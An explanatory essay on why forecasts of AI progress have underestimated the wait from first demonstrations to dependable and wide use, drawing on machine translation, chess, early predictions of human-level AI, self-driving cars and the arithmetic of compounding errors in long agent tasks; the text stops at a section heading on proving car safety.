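# Why AI forecasts have often underestimated the time to practical use

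## The difference between a demonstration, dependable work and wide use

Since the 1950s, researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters have predicted the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), typically by naming a year by which machines will do a task such as translating a text, driving a car or reading an X-ray. Such a prediction can refer to three different dates: when a system first performs the task in a demonstration, when it can do the task dependably without supervision, and when most people who could use such a system do so. These dates can be years apart, and many forecasts that now look far too optimistic mistook the first for one of the other two. Many other forecasts have been too pessimistic, especially since 2021, when AI test scores and AI companies' revenue began to exceed predictions.

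In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that models were becoming impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expected, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines expected. People with short timelines expect machines that can do nearly all human work within a few years, while people with long timelines expect this to take decades. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, quoted Patel's sentence in its review of a survey of forecasts for 2025 and judged that the results largely supported it, with revenue as a possible exception.

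Patel has since moved towards shorter timelines. On November 13, 2026, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Eleven days later, Patel (2026) still held in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

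### Four dates for one task

"Impressive" and "useful" are hard to put a date on, so the claim needs more exact words. One example is the small office job of turning an automatic interview transcript into text that reads well.

A *demonstration* is the first public showing that a system can do a task at least once, under chosen conditions. In interview transcription, for example, someone gives the system a clean ten-minute recording, gets readable text back and posts the result. *Dependable use* begins when the system does the task in ordinary conditions, with errors rare enough that people rely on it without redoing the work. An editor can then publish the transcript without listening to the recording again. *Wide use* means that a large share of those who could use the system do so routinely, in this case most people who publish interviews. An *economic effect* is a measurable change in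 output, prices, wages or employment, such as cheaper transcripts or publishers hiring fewer editors. The *deployment lag* is the time from the demonstration to dependable use, or to wide use where stated.

Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described spending more than a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help with essays, and rated the models "5/10". Models had been shown doing this kind of work by then, but they could not yet do it dependably.

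Wide use can come before dependable work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI coding assistants came into wide use while they still made frequent mistakes, because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. The paper argues that an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system. How rare mistakes need to be therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether someone is there to catch it.

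*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses a different division. It separates invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through the economy), and argues that these run on different timescales. In an example from Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title, language models come first, then an AI code editor, then individuals who build simple apps with it, and finally software that people tailor heavily to themselves. The scheme has no separate stage for dependable use. This omission matters for judging forecasts, because a company can sell a product long before its customers can trust it unattended. It also matters for a dispute about causes,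 in which Patel dismisses slow diffusion as "cope" for abilities the models lack.

### Scoring a forecast

A *capability forecast* is about what a system will be able to do in a test or demonstration, while a *deployment forecast* is about when it will be in dependable or wide use. One person can give very different dates for the two. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but gives full automation a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

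Erdil can, without contradiction, expect fast gains on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. A single score for "AI forecasts" would hide that difference.

Two numbers describe how far off a forecast was:

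- error in years = actual date − predicted date
- waiting-time ratio = (actual date − date of forecast) ÷ (predicted date − date of forecast)

A forecast is *too early* if the event came after the predicted date, which gives a positive error and a ratio above 1, and *too late* if the event came before it, which gives a negative error and a ratio below 1. If someone predicted in 2010 that an event would come in 2015, and it came in 2020, the error is five years and the ratio is 2. If the prediction was made in 2019 for 2020, and the event came in 2022, the error is only two years but the ratio is 3. A prediction made in 2021 for 2031 has an error of minus seven years and a ratio of 0.3 if the event came in 2024.

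A forecast's error needs to be given both in years and as a ratio of actual to predicted time. Years matter to someone choosing a career or building a factory, while the ratio allows a comparison between long and short forecasts and suggests how to correct the next one. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) suggests reading "six months" from the leaders of AI companies as six to 18 months. Taking up to three times as long as predicted sounds poor, but an error of at most a year sounds fairly good.

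Forecasts are harder to score when the event has not happened yet. If someone predicted in December 2020 that an event would happen within two years, and it still has not happened in December 2026, the error is at least four years and the actual wait is at least 3 times the predicted one. Both minimums grow every month until the event happens. A forecast whose date lies ahead cannot be scored unless the event has already happened. This skews any early tally, because the only forecasts for 2030 or 2040 that can be scored today are those that were too cautious. Overly optimistic forecasts will not show up as errors until their dates pass.

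Vague terms are an even bigger problem. Patel admits that seeing Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020 would have made Patel certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It didn't, and Patel concludes that some change in the criteria is justified because people have learned that jobs involve more than they had thought. That seems like the right way to learn, but it makes forecasts impossible to score, since a forecaster who may redefine "artificial general intelligence" after the fact can never be shown to be wrong.

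Even a carefully worded forecast question can become unanswerable or be misread. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category, so the question had no answer. Another was about annualized revenue, the yearly rate implied by a shorter period, which some respondents may have read as the total for the year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the annualized figure, two clearly used the full-year total, and the other 22 could have meant either.

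### The arithmetic of long tasks

Part of the gap between a demonstration and dependable use exists because small error rates compound over many steps. If a task has n independent steps, the system succeeds at each with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is p^n. For example, a system that handles each paragraph of a 100-paragraph interview transcript correctly 99% of the time will get the whole transcript right only 37% of the time.

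| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | about 6,900 steps | 100 steps |

The last two columns come from solving the formula for the number of steps, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) do in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The longest task a system completes with success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. They draw an optimistic lesson from this, since a move from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps but lets a system complete tasks ten times as long. The same formula can therefore explain both a long wait for practical use and a sudden end to that wait.

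Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used similar reasoning to estimate how long the wait might be. The data came from METR, which tests AI systems and reports their *time horizon*, the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Ord assumed a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would reach 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes, 90% on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99% on tasks of less than a minute. Horizons were doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, agents would reach 99% success at any given task length about four years after reaching 50%.

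Those four years are uncertain, because extrapolating from 50% success to 99% is, for now, mostly guesswork. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant risk implies a factor of about three. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, replaced the constant risk with one that falls during a task, and noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. But the risk may not really fall during each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. In Zhao's experiments, two open models did worse on the same opening steps when those steps belonged to a longer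 task.

Differences between test conditions and real work add to the gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because they rely on estimates and compare different mixes of tasks, but a gap that large is hard to explain as noise.

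Systems that can notice and repair their errors finish long tasks more often than their success rate on single steps would suggest. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time. If it makes three independent attempts at every step and takes the majority answer, its success rate per step rises to about 99.97%, and it completes a 100-step task 97% of the time instead of 37%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without an error. The system split the puzzle into minimal subtasks, had several agents vote on each one, and discarded suspicious answers. Few office jobs can be split so neatly, and voting works only if the agents don't all make the same mistake.

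*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how often that condition fails. The Google team collected 136 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and wrote three close variants of each. They asked 18 models all 544 questions six times and calculated how often a model would get 16 out of 16 answers right, with four tries at each of a question's four versions. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right.

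If sixteen answers were independent and each had a 97% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better than this because a model that gets a question right once will usually get it right again. Across the four versions of a question, though, the results were close to what independence would predict. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering one version correctly four times in a row. If the versions were independent, it would have done so on all four 77.4% of the time, and the measured figure was 80.5%. On average across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on every try, which voting among its own answers would not fix.

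It is less clear whether consistency improves as fast as ability. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They measured reliability separately from accuracy and found only small gains in reliability. Progress looks much faster on the Google exam, which does not separate reliability from accuracy. The score for 16 right answers rose from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Anthropic's Claude Fable.

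Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so their exam exaggerates how often models make mistakes on everyday requests. Even human raters, working without calculators or other aids, scored only 90.8% on a single try. People with that error rate are still useful because ordinary work lets them check and correct what they have done. An unattended AI system's job also consists largely of checking and correcting its own work.

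## Machine translation, chess and human-level machines, 1954 to 2015

On January 7, 1954, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York, and it printed English translations almost at once. One of them read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". *The New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page the next day. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who ran the project with IBM, told reporters that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating several languages in important fields.

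In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004), the machine translation historian John Hutchins reconstructed what little the system could do. Its dictionary held 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, with at most two English translations for each. Six rules chose between the two translations or swapped neighboring words. For example, the stem "ugl-" can belong to the Russian word for "angle" or the word for "coal". The program printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya".

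The Georgetown team picked more than 60 sentences for the demonstration. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes" and "They produce starch out of potatoes". The set contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins thinks the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same kind with a larger dictionary. The 20 or so sentences on other topics, which impressed the reporters most, relied on dictionary entries and codes the team had designed for the demonstration.

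Newspapers also printed an estimate, perhaps Dostert's own, that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the 1954 vocabulary with about 17 times the rules. But 80 times as many words make 6,400 times as many possible word pairs in a sentence, and many have their own problems of meaning or word order. In June 1956 Georgetown won a grant for a full-scale project, funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

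Hutchins suspects that Dostert mainly wanted to attract funds, which the demonstration did. Other translation researchers dismissed the demonstration when they read the news reports, and it would be years before they wanted to show any work of their own.

### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the US agencies funding translation research were worried about slow progress, so they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC (1966) counted a text as machine-translated only if the result was useful without human translation or editing, which is close to the definition of dependable use. The committee wrote that by this standard "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text", and it saw no immediate prospect of any. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years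 of work, people had to correct the output. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

ALPAC printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The committee also cited a 1965 study that tested how well people could read Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, raw machine output, and machine output that an editor had corrected.

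| Compared with readers of a human translation | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Raw output was therefore useful, but correcting it used up most of the savings. The Air Force's translation unit spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on corrected machine translation and $33 on outside human translators. Its machine-translated documents took 109 days on average. Outside translators usually needed 65 days plus a little over a day for every 1,000 words.

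ALPAC remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable than the output of a decade later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw, because Georgetown and IBM had built the first system for the sentences it translated, while the later systems were given an unprepared article. The criticism is fair, and for the same reason nobody should have based a forecast on the 1954 results.

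ALPAC put the government's spending over ten years at $20 million, though Hutchins thinks that only $12 million to $13 million was spent on machine translation research in the United States. Substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years after ALPAC's report. The report wasn't the only cause, since Georgetown had received no money after 1963 and Harvard's project had ended in 1964. Some work also continued, including a project at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975. But Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, counted only a few American institutions that still had translation projects.

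It is hard to say when machine translation came into dependable use, because readers need different things from a translation. According to Hutchins (2014), the US Air Force and the US and European atomic energy agencies were running systems in the 1960s, and many readers who wanted information quickly were satisfied with the poor output. Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* describes a turn after 1966 to systems that translated technical documents with human help, and later to the translation of emails and web pages. For the general public, dependable use probably began with free web services, which AltaVista offered from 1997 and Google from 2006, though at first people could rely on them only for the gist of a text. Dostert had forecast a wait of at most five years. Measured to 1997, the wait was 43 years, a waiting-time ratio of nearly 9. Anyone who needs a translation good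 enough to publish without checking would choose a later date.

### Chess

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, 40 years after the prediction and four times the wait Simon had allowed for.

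After that match there was almost no deployment lag. The rules of chess are the same in a championship as anywhere else, and Kasparov was free to play any legal move, so the match had already tested the machine on positions its makers had not chosen. A bad move can lose only a game, so nobody needs to check the machine's play. Deep Blue was a special-purpose computer that IBM soon retired, but in 2006 a commercial program on a personal computer beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

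Dostert had a working demonstration but misjudged how much of the translation task it covered. Anyone could have exposed the mistake that same afternoon by giving the operator a page from a Russian chemistry journal. Simon, who had no winning chess machine in 1957, misjudged how long it would take to build one, and no test available then would have shown him that the wait would be 40 years rather than ten.

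Chess and translation also differed in whether their early methods lasted. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions at the end of each line, and picks the move with the best outcome if both sides play well. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, credits the idea to the mathematicians Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, who published it in the early 1950s. Deep Blue still played this way, with far more computing power. Simon was therefore wrong about how long success would take, but researchers were already using the basic method that would achieve it. Translation needed a new method. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, follows the field from hand-written rules to systems based on large collections of text.

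Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" and used an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd to explain why. City councilmen refuse to give some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", where "they" means the councilmen. If the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. A translator into French has to know which is meant, because French has a masculine and a feminine "they". Grammar alone doesn't settle it, so the translator needs to know something about councils and protests. The rules of chess fit on a page, but translation can require knowledge of anything people write about.

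Some early researchers had hoped that chess would require this broader intelligence too. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a history of the field according to which they believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so even a correct forecast of when a machine would become champion would have been a poor guide to when machines would have general abilities.

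### Predictions of human-level machines

Muehlhauser tracked down the original texts of many early predictions to read them in context. The best-known ones, with the dates they imply, are these:

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | A machine designs better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978 |
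| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine far exceeds the cleverest person | 1994, give or take ten years |
| Marvin Minsky (disputed quotation) | 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |

Writers often date Simon's forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Simon expected machines to be able to do "any work that a man can do" by about 1980, but thought people would still have the greatest economic advantage in some manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. A simpler reading is that Simon made a capability forecast, which failed badly, and a much more cautious deployment forecast, which people rarely quote.

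In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, until about 1979. By 1970 Good's guess for an "ultraintelligent machine" was around 1994. The two descriptions differ somewhat, but in eleven years the expected date had moved 15 years later.

Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the 1967 prediction in a book and did not qualify it in the surrounding text. The 1970 prediction comes from a *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach, who quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also described watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, recalled that the team was changing computers throughout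 the visit and never demonstrated anything. The article misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's expectations in 1970 are unknown, and the quotation should not count as a forecast.

Disappointment affected funding, though accounts differ on how much. In Britain, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's research agency cut its AI funding at around the same time. Yet one of the histories that Muehlhauser consulted calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Much of that money went to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Some offices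 therefore had dependable AI within a generation of the first forecasts, but for tasks far narrower than the founders had in mind.

Danny Hillis remembered that the AI laboratory at MIT was growing explosively when he arrived as a student in 1974. A few years later the problems looked harder. Hillis recalled that the "simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", because the methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

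### Counting the predictions

Because a few quotations can't show whether experts in general were too optimistic, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to answer the question with a larger set of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong converted each of these dates to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which the forecaster put the chance of human-level AI at 50% if there was one. For vague phrases such as "within thirty years", he chose a year based on the surrounding text.

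An analysis of 95 predictions tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. This was the most common range, but it covers only 34 of the 95 predictions. The others were widely scattered, and experts commonly differed by fifty years. The data did not support a second theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

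Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that expert predictions looked just like non-expert ones, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the result in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert intuition or on something else, such as a model. I. J. Good, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title and said the error came from a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

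Armstrong then compared people by what they worked on, treating researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly to build machines with broad human abilities, as a separate group.

| Group | Predicted human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
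| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small but clearly differ. AGI researchers were about as optimistic as futurists, and twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, so asking whether "experts" are too optimistic groups together people with quite different views. People who expect human-level AI soon may also be more likely to enter the field. *AI Timelines*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, suggests that this selection effect makes experts' dates too early, apparently by decades.

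In the original paper, Armstrong and Sotala also compared all these predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that the two groups looked alike. They took this as a sign that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors. The inference is weak, because the failed group could contain only forecasts whose dates had already passed. People in 1965 and people in 2005 may both have guessed 20 years, but the 2005 guess could still be right.

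The paper makes a better point when it distinguishes progress that needs mostly effort and money, which people can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs new ideas, which they can't. Translation needed new ideas. Chess was closer to needing only effort and money, but Simon's forecast was still off by a factor of four.

### Which forecasts people remembered

AI Impacts cut the database from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes only six from before 1980, all of which expected human-level AI sooner than the median wait of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, there would have been only a 1.6% chance of this, so the founders who named dates were probably unusually optimistic.

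Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications make no prediction about the pace of progress, and suspects that skeptics had less reason to write one down. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon told the same panel that translation and pattern recognition might require an entirely different type of computer. Pierce and Shannon gave no date for human-level machines, so a database of dated forecasts would not include them.

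In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, though Dreyfus was far too pessimistic about chess. Armstrong and colleagues admit that, by any reasonable standard, AI's founders would have been expected to be more reliable than Dreyfus. Muehlhauser nevertheless thinks that an outsider would probably have reached a view like Shannon's or Pierce's after 40 hours of study in those years.

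The best evidence against a general mood of optimism is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. Michie reported it in *Nature*, and Muehlhauser gives the figures: 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median at 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys. Grace also noticed that the poll counted for little in the MIRI database, which had 11 other predictions from before 1980. Although the poll had about 63 respondents, the compilers entered it as a single prediction, then accidentally entered it again under another name.

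In 1972 the median respondent expected a wait of fifty years, until 2022. Even if no system in December 2026 has the intelligence of a human adult, that forecast is so far off by four years, a waiting-time ratio of about 1.1. Some of that accuracy is luck, since the poll seems to have offered only about five answers and the respondents disagreed widely. Michie gave few details of the method, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. Still, the median answer was far more accurate than any of the famous predictions.

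AI Impacts later found a similar difference between polls and public statements. Surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than statements by similar people, as one would expect if people with surprising views are keener to publish them. The people who collect the statements add another bias. Muehlhauser calculated that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned database came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The institute that commissioned the collection had close ties to the last two groups.

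Selective memory can't explain everything, though. The poll came six years after ALPAC, when many researchers had already become more cautious, and no survey shows what they believed in 1957 or 1960. Simon and Minsky were also leaders of the field, so their forecasts mattered more than an average colleague's. The surviving record is good evidence that several founders' forecasts were decades too early, but we can't infer much from it about whether most of their colleagues agreed with them.

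## Self-driving cars

Forecasts about self-driving cars should be easier to check than forecasts about human-level machines, since anyone can see whether the driver's seat is empty. Demonstrations began early. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at the carmaker Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 about a 1986 demonstration in which a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads. In 1995, another Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for 98% of a roughly 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes, and steered for the other 50 miles or so.

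DARPA, the US military's research agency, then offered prizes for vehicles with nobody on board. In March 2004 no entrant finished a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one got stuck after just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won. The 2007 race took place on a disused air base laid out like a town, where the cars had to obey traffic law among other moving vehicles. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's won. Anyone who extrapolated from those three races would have expected self-driving cars soon.

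Google began its project in 2009 with engineers from the races. The team's first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over, and it succeeded by late 2010. The car had to complete each route only once, so this was a demonstration in the strict sense. Karpathy remembers a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 as "a perfect drive" and thought at the time the technology was very close.

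The public could first ride in a car with no driver in October 2020, when Waymo, the company that Google's parent Alphabet had formed from the project, opened its service in part of the Phoenix area. The service opened to everyone in San Francisco, where traffic is much denser, in June 2024. The deployment lag to the Phoenix opening was about 34 years from the 1986 truck, but six from Karpathy's ride. The truck had shown only a small part of what driving involves, so the fairer estimate of the time from a convincing demonstration to a service is six to ten years, counted from Karpathy's ride to the openings in Phoenix and San Francisco.

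Waymo's main rival, Cruise, which General Motors owned, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the center of a major American city, according to Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road after a human driver had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors closed the business in December 2024. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) notes that the federal road safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million for concealing data about the incident, and argues that the crash alone would not have led to a penalty.

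### The forecasts

In a TED talk in March 2015, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said that his older son was 11 and could get a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure this didn't happen. This was partly a statement of ambition, but it implied a date of about September 2019. A year later, at a festival in Austin, Urmson gave a better forecast. He said that people had heard estimates of three years and of thirty, that both were partly right, and that places with easy roads and good weather would get the cars first.

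Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in 2019 that a million robotaxis (self-driving taxis) would be on the road by 2020. IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30* compares that prediction with Tesla's targets for the end of 2025 of 500 vehicles in the Austin area and 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla reached about 30 in Austin and 130 in the Bay Area. All the Austin cars still had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and the Bay Area cars had a person behind the wheel. In July 2025, Musk had also said the service would be available to half the US population by the end of that year.

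The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more cautious. On January 1, 2018, when many car executives were promising self-driving cars within a few years, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and said he would score them every year until 2050. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the end of 2024, eight years ahead of that date, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". Brooks does not fully concede the point, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo sometimes won't stop exactly where the passenger wants.

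| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened by December 2026 | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, March 2015: a boy of 11 will not need a driver's license | About September 2019 | Not yet | At least 2.6 |
| Musk, April 2019: a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | Not yet | At least 4.5 |
| Musk, July 2025: robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Not yet | At least 3 |
| Brooks, January 2018: taxis with free choice of stops in a major city | Not before 2032 | 2024, with remote help | Below 0.5 |

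Urmson's score depends heavily on which event it is measured to. He gave the talk four and a half years before the predicted date and five and a half years before the Phoenix service opened, so measured to that opening, the ratio is only 1.2. His forecast was fairly good for dependable use in one favorable place, but far too early for wide use.

Forecasts over much shorter periods can also overestimate the time needed. On May 27, 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave October 1 as its central estimate for the first paid public ride in Waymo's new car, the Ojai. Waymo began charging for Ojai rides on July 29, after about half the predicted time.

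Most of Brooks's entries have the form "no earlier than", so they can be wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks predicted, for example, that driverless cars would not have their own high-speed lanes before 2024. That was right, since nobody is even planning such lanes, but it would be equally right if they opened in 2050. Brooks judges the list by a stricter standard and calls it as a whole "a little too optimistic". The clearest example of this optimism is the prediction that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, which enthusiasts called pessimistic. The electric share was 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers were hurrying to claim a tax credit before it ended, and below 8% in each of the two previous quarters.

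Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that industry executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none came true, though a few might count if remote help were allowed. But Brooks has recently been too cautious about Waymo's growth. In January 2026 Brooks expected Waymo to go from five US cities to ten by the end of the year, and it had reached 15 by mid-September.

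### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy told Patel that self-driving cars have taken so long because progress is "a march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each nine takes about as much work as the one before. Karpathy thinks that the Tesla team got through two or three nines in about five years and that more remain.

At Tesla's pace, engineers would need roughly seven to ten years to bring a car that fails on one ride in ten down to American drivers' rate of reported crashes, and 11 to 16 years to bring it down to their rate of deaths. Waymo's passengers in California travel about four miles per ride, so such a car fails about every 40 miles. American drivers have one reported crash per 526,000 miles, which requires about four more nines, and one death per 92 million miles, which requires more than six. The time estimates are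 loose, because Karpathy was unsure how many nines the team had gained, and a failure in a demonstration is more often a wrong turn than a crash. Still, they are roughly consistent with the ten years between Karpathy's perfect drive and the opening in San Francisco.

Each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the distance between failures by ten, as it does the length of task a system can complete. Adding nines at a steady rate therefore increases that distance exponentially, and the cars may have been improving just as fast in the years when they seemed to make no progress. A passenger who takes ten rides without a failure can't tell whether the car fails every thousand miles or every million.

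Karpathy's claim that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work rests on experience rather than data. The work might increase with each nine, because a fault that appears every 10,000 miles takes ten times as much driving to find as one that appears every 1,000, though a growing fleet partly offsets this. Patel suggested instead that the delay arose because much of the decade went into giving cars basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have. Karpathy wasn't convinced that newer models have these abilities without gaps.

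### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

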